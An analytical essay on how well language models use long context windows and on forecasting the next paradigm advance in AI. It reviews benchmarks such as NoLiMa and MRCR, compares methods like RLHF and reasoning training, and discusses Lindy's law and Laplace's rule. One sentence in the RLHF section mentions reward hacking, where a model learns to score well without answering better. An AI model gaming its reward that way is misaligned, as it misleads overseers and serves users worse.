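*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) tested models on questions such as who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, giving them one document that contained the answer and many that didn't. Models did best when the right document came near the beginning or end of the input. The effect of position may depend on the task, because Chroma found no notable difference in 2025 when it placed the relevant text at 11 different positions.

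RULER, a 2024 benchmark, has 13 tasks in four groups: retrieval, chains of references, aggregation and question answering. In a typical chain, A is set to 512 in one place, B is set equal to A much later, and C is set equal to B later still, and the model has to name every variable with the value 512. At 128,000 tokens, *Long Context Benchmarks* lists only two models above 90%, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Jamba 1.5 Large, with GPT-4 at 81.2%.

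### Questions that share no words with the answer

*NoLiMa* (2025) removes the words that the question and the needle share in the needle test. One question is "Which character has been to Helsinki?" and the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki and infer that Yuki has been there. In one comparison at 32,000 tokens, the score was 98.5% when the question repeated the needle's words and 25.9% when it didn't.

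Chroma objects that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests both knowledge and reading. A model that had never heard of the Kiasma museum would fail a question that depends on it, however short the text. But missing knowledge can't explain a decline in scores as the text gets longer, because the model knows the same facts at every length.

Small models still had trouble with NoLiMa in late 2026. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the score of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. On a question-answering task over the same range, it fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%. The second result alone would suggest that the model coped quite well with long inputs. The paper's remedy, which adjusts how a model handles token positions, raised the NoLiMa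 score of the slightly larger Qwen2.5-7B at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%, still well below the 36.7% that the unmodified model reached at 4,000.

Chroma varied how closely each question resembled its needle, the passage containing the answer. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight input lengths, in nearly 200,000 calls. When the input was short, the stronger models could answer even the questions that least resembled their needles. As the input grew, performance fell on all the questions, and it fell faster on those with less resemblance.

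Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. For a question about the best writing tip from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best tip from a professor and another gave the worst advice from the classmate. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Claude models often replied that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models gave confident wrong answers most often. This may be Chroma's most important result in practice, because real document collections contain many near-duplicates, such as successive drafts of a contract.

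Chroma sells retrieval software and profits if people distrust long context windows, but it published its code, and its results agree with those of university researchers. The more serious limitation is that the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

### Losses even when the model finds everything

Du and colleagues tested whether finding the information is the only difficulty. They used short problems in school mathematics, general knowledge and programming, plus a task in which the model is given the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them. They put the problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with thousands of tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. In separate runs, they had the model recite the problem and the question, and counted only exact copies as correct.

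Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly with 30,000 tokens of context, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

The essays might have distracted the model, so the team replaced them with blank spaces. In one problem, x₁ = 100, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 46. Without the spaces, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it writes that x₂ equals 100 and then, three lines later, that it can't work out x₃ because it doesn't have the value of x₂.

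The team then blocked attention to the padding, so the model could use only the tokens of the original short prompt. But the question appeared as many as 30,000 positions after the problem.

| Task | Llama, short | Llama, 30,000 blocked tokens | Mistral, short | Mistral, 30,000 blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
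| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Irrelevant tokens received no attention weight here, so dilution can't explain these losses. Du and colleagues connect them to earlier findings that training biases models towards some token positions. If that is right, a model could solve a problem easily at a familiar distance but fail to solve it at an unfamiliar one.

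The larger commercial models mostly lost less than Llama and Mistral, which are small. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o fell from 87.8% to 80.8% in school mathematics and lost nothing on the variables task. Gemini 2.0 improved in mathematics, from 83.2% to 89.4%. Claude had the largest drop among the commercial models, from 82.2% to 14.6% in general knowledge, but this result may be unreliable. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so Claude probably failed to give a usable answer in many cases. The paper also prints identical figures for Claude on two different tasks, which looks like a copying error.

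Researchers disagree about how much this matters compared with failures to find the information. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. It extends NoLiMa to a million characters, roughly 250,000 English tokens, and requires models to cite the sentences that support their answers. The two positions are compatible if models fail to find information more often in realistic texts, because Du and colleagues made finding it as easy as they could to isolate the other problem.

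One remedy is to have the model recite the relevant information and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of input, this raised Mistral's mathematics score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to four points on a RULER task. The method only works if the model can find the information first. It also amounts to a small retrieval system inside the long window, which some had hoped would replace retrieval.

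### Eight similar requests in a million tokens

The laboratories now mostly report a harder test called MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). The input is a very long conversation with several nearly identical requests. For example, the user might ask for a poem about the sea eight times, among many other requests, and finally ask the model to repeat the sixth poem. Searching for "sea" would find all eight, so the model has to keep track of their order. OpenAI's tables give scores on the eight-request version for different ranges of input length. The first two rows below come from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, as reproduced by CodingFleet, and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

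| Model | 128,000–256,000 tokens | 256,000–512,000 | 512,000 to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 79.3% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not listed | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | not listed | 100.0% | 96.3% |

Astra's result is a very large improvement in six months, and Willison wrote that with it OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges". Earlier in the year, Anthropic reported a rise from 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens. Both models offered a million-token window, so the gain came from better use of the window, not a bigger one. Google was first to a million tokens but had made less progress on this test. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% at 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at a million.

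Scores from different laboratories are not comparable, because a model that reasons longer before answering does better. OpenAI reports the best score from any reasoning setting, and Anthropic used its maximum setting. *Long Context Benchmarks* found three scores for GPT-5.2 at around 256,000 tokens, ranging from 63.9% to 77.0% depending on who ran the test and how they averaged the results. CodingFleet lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 32.2% in the longest range, less than half of what Anthropic reported for the older Opus 4.6. Either the newer model was much worse at this task, or the test conditions differed. Astra's table has no scores for Claude or Gemini.

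A single figure for effective context length, the input length up to which a model still meets a stated standard, can mislead because it depends heavily on the standard chosen. In these results, GPT-5.5's effective length is 64,000 tokens if the standard is 85%, 512,000 if it is 80%, and the full million if it is 70%. The model first fell below 85% between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, where it scored 83.1%. It scored higher between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, so differences of a few points may be noise.

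MRCR tests whether a model can find and copy text. OpenAI has published the test, so developers can train for its format. Another test, Graphwalks, fills the window with links between meaningless codes, and one of its tasks is to find which codes can be reached from a starting point in a given number of steps. Opus 4.6 scored about 40% on this task at a million tokens, and 71.1% on the simpler task of finding the codes that link directly to a given one. Astra's 96.3% on MRCR is strong evidence that it can locate the right item in a million tokens, but weaker evidence that it can combine a thousand scattered facts.

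### Beyond a million tokens

Full attention over 12 million tokens would involve 144 times as many pairs of tokens as over one million. Developers of longer windows therefore try to compute only the pairs that matter, an approach called sparse attention. The difficulty is choosing those pairs without much computation. DeepSeek's version attends to a small selection of tokens, but the part that selects them still compares every query with every key.

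Subquadratic, a Miami start-up, claimed in 2026 to have solved this problem and launched a model with a 12-million-token window. The company's own figures are 92.1% at 12 million tokens on the needle test, the easiest of the long-context tests, and 83 on MRCR, nine points above GPT-5.5. Llama 4 Scout has a ten-million-token window, but aicentral cites independent testing in which its recall got worse beyond one million.

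Even a reliable window of 12 million tokens would eventually fill up. An agent that reads and writes half a million tokens a day would fill it in 24 days, and would then have to remove some of the contents to continue.

### Summaries, notes and search

In practice, agents use other software to manage a limited context window. The simplest method is compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of its history with its own summary. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, Anthropic added compaction to its service for developers with Opus 4.6, the same release that made a million-token window available in an Opus model.

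Each round of summarizing loses details. If each round keeps 90% of the details that will matter later, 59% are left after five rounds and 35% after ten. In programming, OpenAI says, compaction can drop why a fix failed or how a component behaves.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a different method in Codex, its programming agent. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for anything the notes left out, such as a test result from hours before. OpenAI launched the feature as an experiment in September 2026 and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. AutoGPT used much the same idea in 2023, when it stored its history for later search, but the model that now selects what to write down and look up is far more capable.

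These methods seem to help even a model that scores nearly 100% on MRCR. Willison reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software on ARC-AGI-3, a test in unfamiliar interactive environments, and 99.9% with software that used compaction and preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The second run was also cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. Because the software changed both, the result doesn't show how much compaction contributed.

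Notes and searches can also fail. The model may not write down a detail that later matters, or may not search when it should. An error in the notes can persist long after the original evidence has left the window.

### Long windows in 2026

Context windows have grown as large as promised. By aicentral's count, five leading models offered a million tokens in early 2026. Open models such as MiniMax's M3 do too (The Decoder, *MiniMax M3*). Prices have also come down. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic charges its standard rate across the whole million-token window of Claude Fable 5.2, although OpenAI still charges double for long inputs.

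Models could not use that capacity reliably until later. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.4% on MRCR at a million tokens in mid-2025, more than a year after Google first offered a window of that size. If Astra's score holds up in independent tests, anyone who expected in early 2024 that models would soon find whatever they needed in a million tokens was about two and a half years early. With a model as good as Astra, a user who has one long contract or a medium-sized program may well not need a separate search.

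Long context underdelivered as memory and as a general replacement for retrieval. A law library doesn't fit into a million tokens, and sending even a tenth of it with every question would be wasteful. A model retains nothing from its window afterwards unless other software saves the text and supplies it again. This verdict is less secure than the one on the legal research tools, because the makers of those tools put their promises in advertisements. Lee and colleagues asked a question in their title, and Anthropic warned against expecting too much. The expectation was widespread, but dated statements of it by prominent people are hard to find.

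## What the four cases share, and how they differ from the additions that worked

| Method | Claim and date | Strongest test against it | Strongest evidence for it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loops | A loop around GPT-4 would do long tasks alone within about a year (spring 2023) | Mialon and colleagues: AutoGPT got one of 245 medium-difficulty questions right | In simulated household chores, the loop succeeded 48.5% of the time and a specially trained model 30.6% | Programmers use agents widely |
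| Prompt search | Automatic search reliably finds much better prompts than people do (2022–2023) | Did worse than "Let's think step by step" on three of five models | Beat that phrase by 8.4 points in school mathematics, on a model without instruction tuning | Useful for fitting a model to one job |
| Retrieval | Legal research tools would "avoid" hallucinations (2023) | Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of 202 hard questions | Legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval | An ordinary part of AI products |
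| Long context | Models would use a million tokens well enough to replace search and memory (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.4% on the eight-request test at a million tokens (2025) | GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on the same kind of test (September 2026) | Million-token windows are normal, but agents still keep notes and search them |

### How the failures differ

All four methods give a model something extra: more turns, better instructions, relevant documents or more room. How much that helps depends on what the model can do with it. On GAIA, GPT-4 Turbo without any tools answered 13.0% of the Level 1 questions and 5.5% of the harder Level 2 questions. AutoGPT, which ran the older GPT-4 in a loop, scored 14.4% and 0.4%. An ordinary model update therefore helped about as much as the loop on the easy questions and much more on the harder ones.

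Agent loops failed mainly because they were unreliable and their errors compounded over long tasks. The legal tools were also unreliable, but they fell short even without compounding errors, because their vendors had promised almost no errors.

Long-context models were judged by the needle-in-a-haystack test, which was easier than the real task. Retrieval had a milder version of this problem. The early experiments searched Wikipedia, and vendors tended to count invented legal cases, which are rarer than real cases that a tool misdescribes.

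Training replaced much of what prompt search used to find, since models now work through a problem without a special phrase in the prompt. It also replaced part of the agent scaffolds of 2023, such as instructions to plan and to check facts. Agent loops and long-context recall came later than expected. Most of the methods therefore fell short for more than one reason, and choosing the main one is partly subjective.

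### What the successful additions showed at release

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on the kind of work its users wanted done, whereas the needle test had no such connection to real use. In a sample of customers' prompts, about 46% asked for a piece of writing, 12% asked an open question and 11% asked for ideas.

The training data was small by the standards of the field. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for the contractors' example answers, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. It could also follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although the training data contained very few of either.

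The paper also reported failures. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and its first version did worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers called this decline an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. They concluded that human feedback was "a promising direction", a much weaker claim than Casetext or Thomson Reuters made.

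Other developers adopted RLHF. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) names ChatGPT, Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude among the leading models that used it. This adoption is good evidence that developers found RLHF worth its cost, though companies copy each other and retrieval also spread widely.

The o1 results were more uneven than the headlines suggested. OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o, its previous leading model, in 54 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad academic test, but the overall score rose by less than three points. High scores leave little room for improvement, so the share of GPT-4o's errors that o1 eliminated is a useful measure.

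| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3% | 94.8% | 87% |
| AIME 2024 (Olympiad qualifier) | 9.3% | 74.4% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 77.3% | 54% |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 69.1% | 78.2% | 29% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 23% |

(Elsewhere in the same announcement, GPT-4o's AIME score is 12%.) The gains were very large in mathematics and much smaller on general academic questions. OpenAI also had people compare answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, the early version of o1 it released. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

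o1 attracted attention at once. In *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024), a discussion on a forum about computer-checked proofs, Adam Topaz wrote within minutes that the news was "all over twitter". Jason Rute found it exciting and recognised the approach, which resembled existing methods for proving theorems by computer, but he wanted more tests. Hundreds of people asked ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, how o1 would do. ARC Prize found only modest scores and asked why they were so far below o1's results in mathematics. AutoGPT also caused great excitement in its first days, so early excitement doesn't distinguish methods that worked from those that fell short. Unlike AutoGPT, o1 had large measured gains over the obvious alternative on its first day.

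### A large addition in aggregate data

A method that is a large and general addition should eventually show up in measures that combine many models and tests. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, looked for changes of pace in four such measures. One was Epoch AI's own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Another was the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The other two were an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

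The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the next six months. For three of the four measures, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

Faster improvement soon matters more than the initial jump. In a hypothetical example, scores without reasoning rise by six points a year, while reasoning adds five points at once and then raises the rate to 15 points a year. After one year, the reasoning models are 14 points ahead, and only five of those points come from the jump. After three years, they are 32 points ahead.

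WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on these conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

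The data can't show that reasoning training alone caused the change. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months, and several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well. The study also provides little evidence about RLHF, because its longest series starts in March 2022, the month of the InstructGPT paper, and so has no earlier trend for comparison.

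A straight line fits the models without reasoning fairly well, with no obvious break when agent loops or million-token windows appeared. This is only weak evidence against those methods, because better retrieval or a longer memory would barely affect scores on mathematics and programming tests.

### Three rules for picking winners

Three rules for predicting in advance which methods would succeed seem plausible. A successful method might be one that changes the model's weights, one that keeps improving as developers use more computation on it, or one that brings gains on many tasks at once.

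Chain-of-thought prompting also gave large gains, and it required no training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a prompt containing eight sample problems with the reasoning written out. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. It helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they had without it.

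| Method | Changes the weights | Keeps improving with more computation | Gains on many tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loops | No | No, longer runs often did harm in 2023 | No | Fell short, then succeeded late in programming |
| Prompt search | No | No, gains levelled off | Yes, in the first papers | Fell short |
| Retrieval | Not those of the model that answers | Unclear | Mainly where the model lacks facts | Fell short |
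| Long context | Yes | No, scores fell as inputs grew | No | Fell short, then partly succeeded late |
| RLHF | Yes | Only a little | Yes | Addition |
| Reasoning training | Yes | Yes | Large gains on some, small on others | Addition |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | No | Yes with larger models | Mostly mathematics and logic | Absorbed into reasoning training |

The rule about weights holds for five of the first six methods. Long context is the exception, because developers have to train a model to handle long inputs. Changing the weights is also not enough on its own, since the versions of GPT-3 tuned on public data were disappointing.

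Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't fit this rule as well. Anyone who had applied the rule in 2022 would have dismissed the technique, which later led to reasoning models. A defender could argue that it became a lasting addition only when developers trained models to reason, which did change the weights. Even so, the rule seems more useful for describing where a useful technique ends up than for identifying one early.

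The rule about computation comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), in which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with the addition of learning from self-play. Sutton concluded that building in human knowledge helps a system in the short term, but that the gains level off and the approach can even hold back later progress.

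Reasoning training fits Sutton's rule well. OpenAI's charts show o1's accuracy rising steadily with more training and more time to think, but on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computation again. More computation doesn't help by itself, though. When Wei and colleagues had models print a row of dots in place of the reasoning, scores were about the same as with no reasoning.

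RLHF fits the rule badly. Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 models of up to 200 billion weights and found that RLHF used extra computation less efficiently than pre-training. In one comparison, RLHF raised the average score on five benchmarks from 50.7% to 52.3%. Results improved noticeably when the model wrote four answers to each training prompt instead of one, but going from eight to 16 added little and lowered the score on a test of general chat. One likely reason is that the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies two main obstacles: reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without answering better, and a loss of variety in the model's answers.

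Hou and colleagues focused on reasoning tasks, while InstructGPT succeeded most at following instructions, so their results may understate what RLHF can gain from more computation. Even so, someone who backed only methods that scale well would probably have passed over RLHF, one of the two clear successes.

Sutton's rule is also ambiguous before the results are in. He names search and learning as the two methods that scale, and prompt search is a kind of search, but its gains level off, which becomes clear only after many rounds. His remarks about built-in human knowledge are a better guide to what will work. GPT-4 Turbo needed instructions to plan and check facts in the agent tests, but these hardly helped the stronger Claude 3 Opus, as Sutton would have expected.

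The rule about many tasks is close to circular, because a paradigm addition is by definition a method with large and general gains. The rule can predict something only if we apply it to the first published results, and prompt search scores well on those, because APE and OPRO both did well on most of the tasks in their first papers.

Early results can also make a method look more broadly useful than it is. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers of models answering with and without a chain of thought. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as following a program, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. In the team's own tests on MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the answer.

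"To CoT or not to CoT?", by Sprague and colleagues, appeared in the same month as o1. It recommended going beyond prompting, for example by training models more heavily to reason. A reader who applied the rule about many tasks might instead have expected little from training models to produce longer chains of thought. That reader would have been right that the gains would concentrate in mathematics and similar subjects, but badly wrong about how much those gains would matter.

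None of the three rules is a reliable test. The rule about computation has the best claim to be a real prediction, since Sutton published it before any of these outcomes, but it gets RLHF wrong. The rule about weights has a better score, but such a rule is easy to find in hindsight. A rule that sorted the six methods by coin toss would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting them all right. If people try 20 such rules, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 27%, or 90% if one mistake is allowed, as it must be for the rule about weights. This calculation is too harsh, because real rules have reasons behind them, but it does show that six cases are weak evidence for a rule.

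InstructGPT and o1 also came with measurements, while the most confident claims for the four failures came before careful tests. This difference comes mostly from how this comparison selects its cases, because a method can only fall short of a claim if someone made the claim first.

### Right but early

Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that people often predict correctly what technology will do but get the timing wrong. The essay starts from a 1988 book about MIT's Media Lab, whose researchers expected much of what became ordinary life in the following decades, though few of them got rich from it. One investor expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was repeatedly disappointed until they suddenly did. Inventors imagined virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before screens and computers were good enough for it.

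Experts can also be wrong about what is holding an idea back. The AI researcher Donald Michie wrote in 1970 that his colleagues broadly agreed hardware was not the main obstacle to machine intelligence. Gwern thinks the success of deep learning shows that the computers of the time were at least a million times too weak.

Gwern writes that no number of failures proves that people should never try a good idea again, but repeated failure is a reason to try it less often. He compares this to Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. Each option is picked with a probability equal to the current chance that it is the best. An approach that has failed many times and now has a 2% chance of being the best still gets about one try in 50, so someone will be trying it when better components finally make it work.

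This is a good argument for revisiting old ideas, but it doesn't show how many failed ideas were just too early. Gwern's main examples are technologies that eventually succeeded, so they leave out ideas that have kept failing.

The more serious objection is that calling a method "early" can excuse any failure. If a supporter never gives a date, waiting can't prove them wrong. Being early also doesn't defend a claim about what a product can do now. Richards told people on 30 March 2023 that they could "now" give AutoGPT "whatever task you like", according to Know Your Meme. The legal vendors also described products that lawyers could already buy.

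If a method fell short because it came too early, when models were too weak, it should work better as models improve. Agent loops pass this test, since the same loop succeeded far more often with a stronger model. Long-context recall passes too. Prompt search doesn't, at least for general reasoning. It has helped less as models have improved, so it may have come closer to too late than too early.

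Even for agents, the evidence for "early" is strongest in programming. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Fortune (2026) that handing work to the programming agent Devin had seemed futuristic two years before and was now standard for engineering teams. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, had made a broader prediction in early 2025 that agents would soon start a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* reports that 2025 ended without equivalent agents for other kinds of work.

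## How forecasters turn past additions into an expected rate

No rule reliably predicts which methods will succeed, so forecasters often estimate how often one does instead. They use the dates of past additions, or the number of years without one, to calculate the likely wait until the next addition. Several of these calculations use the same formula with different inputs.

### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten uses the simplest method. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. Alexander applies it to the wait since the last big discovery. If that wait has lasted T years, the chance of another discovery within the next t years is

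P = t / (T + t)

The formula assumes that someone is asking at a random moment between two discoveries. There is then a 25% chance that the moment falls in the last quarter of the wait, in which case the time remaining is at most a third of the time already gone. The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 25% chance of something equally important within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, which makes it 16 years old, so the chance of something equally important to it reaches 25% after about five years and 50% after 16.

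Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus both think language models are a dead end. LeCun expects general intelligence to come from another kind of deep learning, and Marcus expects it to come from deep learning combined with something else. Alexander replies that even if the missing piece is as big as the Transformer or deep learning, there is a 25% chance that someone will find it in the next three to five years. People who think language models are enough expect general intelligence at about the same time.

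He considers the objection that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. He writes that growth in the number of researchers roughly cancels this effect in most fields, and that the number has grown unusually fast in AI. He therefore treats the Lindy figure as an upper bound on the wait. He also expects a new paradigm to become useful quickly, because developers spent most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the computing power now exists.

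The Lindy formula does not account for failed candidates. Its only input is the date of the last success, so it would give 25% for the Transformer no matter how many other methods researchers had tried since 2017.

Another of Alexander's arguments does depend on how often promising methods fail. He thinks AI companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, he thinks they would spend a few months trying proposals they already have "lying around" until one worked. A few months might be enough if one proposal in five works, but probably not if only one in 200 does, and Alexander doesn't estimate the rate. A reader also asked whether smaller laboratories, which can't afford to compete on scale, would already be trying these proposals. If they are, some of the proposals have already failed.

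### Objections from Alexander's readers

Commenters at Astral Codex Ten objected that the forecast rests on a single data point and changes wildly depending on when it is made. In 2007, 40 years after the multi-layer perceptron, the law would have predicted another 40-year wait, but deep learning arrived three years later. In 2011, one year after deep learning arrived, it would have predicted a one-year wait, but the Transformer took six years.

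One defender answered that the law sometimes predicts the next breakthrough too early and sometimes too late, but is well calibrated overall. That is true if people ask at random moments, but another reader pointed out that they don't. They probably ask most often just after a breakthrough, when T is small, and the law then tends to predict the next one too soon.

Whether the expected wait should grow as time passes depends on what one already knows. Some readers who found the growth odd gave examples that show this. If buses run every 20 minutes and the last one left 17 minutes ago, the next is probably close. If a radioactive sample makes a Geiger counter click once a minute on average, a minute of silence doesn't change the expected wait. But a video-game player hunting for a rare item, without knowing how rare it is, should become more pessimistic with each failure, since every failure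 suggests a lower rate. Lindy's law is designed for the third situation, in which the waiting time is the only evidence. AI forecasters have more evidence, including the dates of earlier discoveries.

A more technical comment identified the law's hidden assumption. It corresponds to Bayesian reasoning that starts from a power law for the length of waits, and a power law has an exponent that someone has to choose:

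P = 1 − (T / (T + t))^α

Setting α to 1 gives Lindy's law. For the Transformer, the chance of an equal advance within three years is 25% with α = 1, 44% with α = 2 and 13% with α = ½. We can't tell from a single waiting time which exponent is right. With α = 1, extremely long waits are likely enough to make the average wait infinite, so Alexander's "nine more years" is a median, not an average.

Several readers preferred to use the gaps between discoveries. The simplest version assumes that additions arrive at random but at a constant rate of λ a year, so the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The two approaches give very different answers when applied to Alexander's own dates.

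| Calculation | Input | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, from deep learning | 16 years since 2010 | 16% |
| Lindy's law, from the Transformer | 9 years since 2017 | 25% |
| Lindy's law, from reasoning models | 2 years since 2024 | 60% |
| Constant rate after 1967 | 4 additions in 59 years | 18% |
| Constant rate after 2010 | 3 additions in 16 years | 43% |

The rows don't all predict the same thing. The first is about an advance as big as deep learning, the third is about one as big as reasoning training, and the last two count every entry on the list equally. Much of the disagreement about the next paradigm may therefore be about how big an advance has to be to count as one.

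Leaving a success off the list also lowers the estimated rate. One commenter noted that Alexander omits backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust the weights in a network with several layers, and dated its breakthrough to a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart and others. Including it would raise the rate after 1967 from one addition every 15 years to one every 12, and would break up the 43-year gap before deep learning. Omitting a failed method doesn't change the estimate, because only successes are counted.

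### The Median Group's count of insights

The Median Group, a research group that published its first model in 2018, counts discoveries instead of years. According to a review of AI forecasts by Epoch AI, the group collected historical discoveries that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1990s network design that helped models handle sequences such as sentences. It then fitted a straight line to the discoveries made since 1945, which gives a rate of r discoveries a year.

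The user supplies a guess about f, the fraction of the insights needed for general intelligence that researchers have already found. If they have found K so far, the total is K/f, and the remaining wait is

years = K(1 − f) / (f × r)

Suppose researchers have found 100 insights (K) and add 1.5 a year (r). If those 100 are 80% of the total (f), 25 remain, and finding them would take about 17 years. If they are 50% of the total, finding the rest would take 67 years, and if they are 10%, it would take 600. Nobody knows f, so careful historical work on K and r narrows the estimate much less than one might hope.

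Users who don't want to guess a value can have the model use a Pareto (power-law) distribution. With an exponent of 1, the chance of finding the last insight within t years is t / (K/r + t), where K/r is the time it would take to make all the known discoveries at the current rate. This is Lindy's law with K/r in place of T.

According to Epoch AI, the model gives a 4% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median arrival date after the year 3000. When asked to divide their trust among five forecasting models, Epoch AI's staff gave this one 3% and gave 50% to a model based on the computing power needed to match the brain. The main doubt raised in the review is whether progress follows a straight line, since it could slow if researchers found the easiest insights first, or speed up as more people joined the search.

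Failed methods don't enter this model either. Only significant discoveries count towards K or r, and f concerns only future successes. A discovery can also count as significant without being important enough to be a paradigm addition, so r would overstate the rate of paradigm additions if used to estimate it.

### Laplace's rule and Davidson's priors

Nobody can calculate a rate from past successes for an event that has never happened. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on this difficulty in the case of the sunrise, and his rule of succession gives the chance of success on the next trial after s successes in n trials:

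P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the estimate is never exactly 0 or 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) applies the rule to general AI, counting each year since the field's founding conference in 1956 as a trial. By the end of 2021 there were 65 failures and no successes, so the rule gives a chance of 1/67, or about 1.5%, for 2022.

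Over the next m years, the chance is m / (n + 1 + m). This is again Lindy's law, with T equal to n + 1. For 2021 to 2036, the formula gives 15/81, or 18.5%.

The rule starts out far too optimistic. In 1956, with each year counted as one trial, it would have given a 50% chance of general AI within a year and 91% within ten years. With daily trials, it would have given a 50% chance on the first day. After 65 years, daily trials give almost the same probability for 2036 as yearly ones.

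Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which the Epoch AI article explains, tries to fix the starting point with a little background knowledge. He called the result a "semi-informative prior", meaning a first estimate based on only a few general facts. If p is the chance of success on the first trial and v is the number of imaginary successes, the chance after n failures is

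P = v / (v/p + n)

A larger v means more confidence in the initial estimate. Starting from p = 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the chance to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly used v = 1 and counted from 1956.

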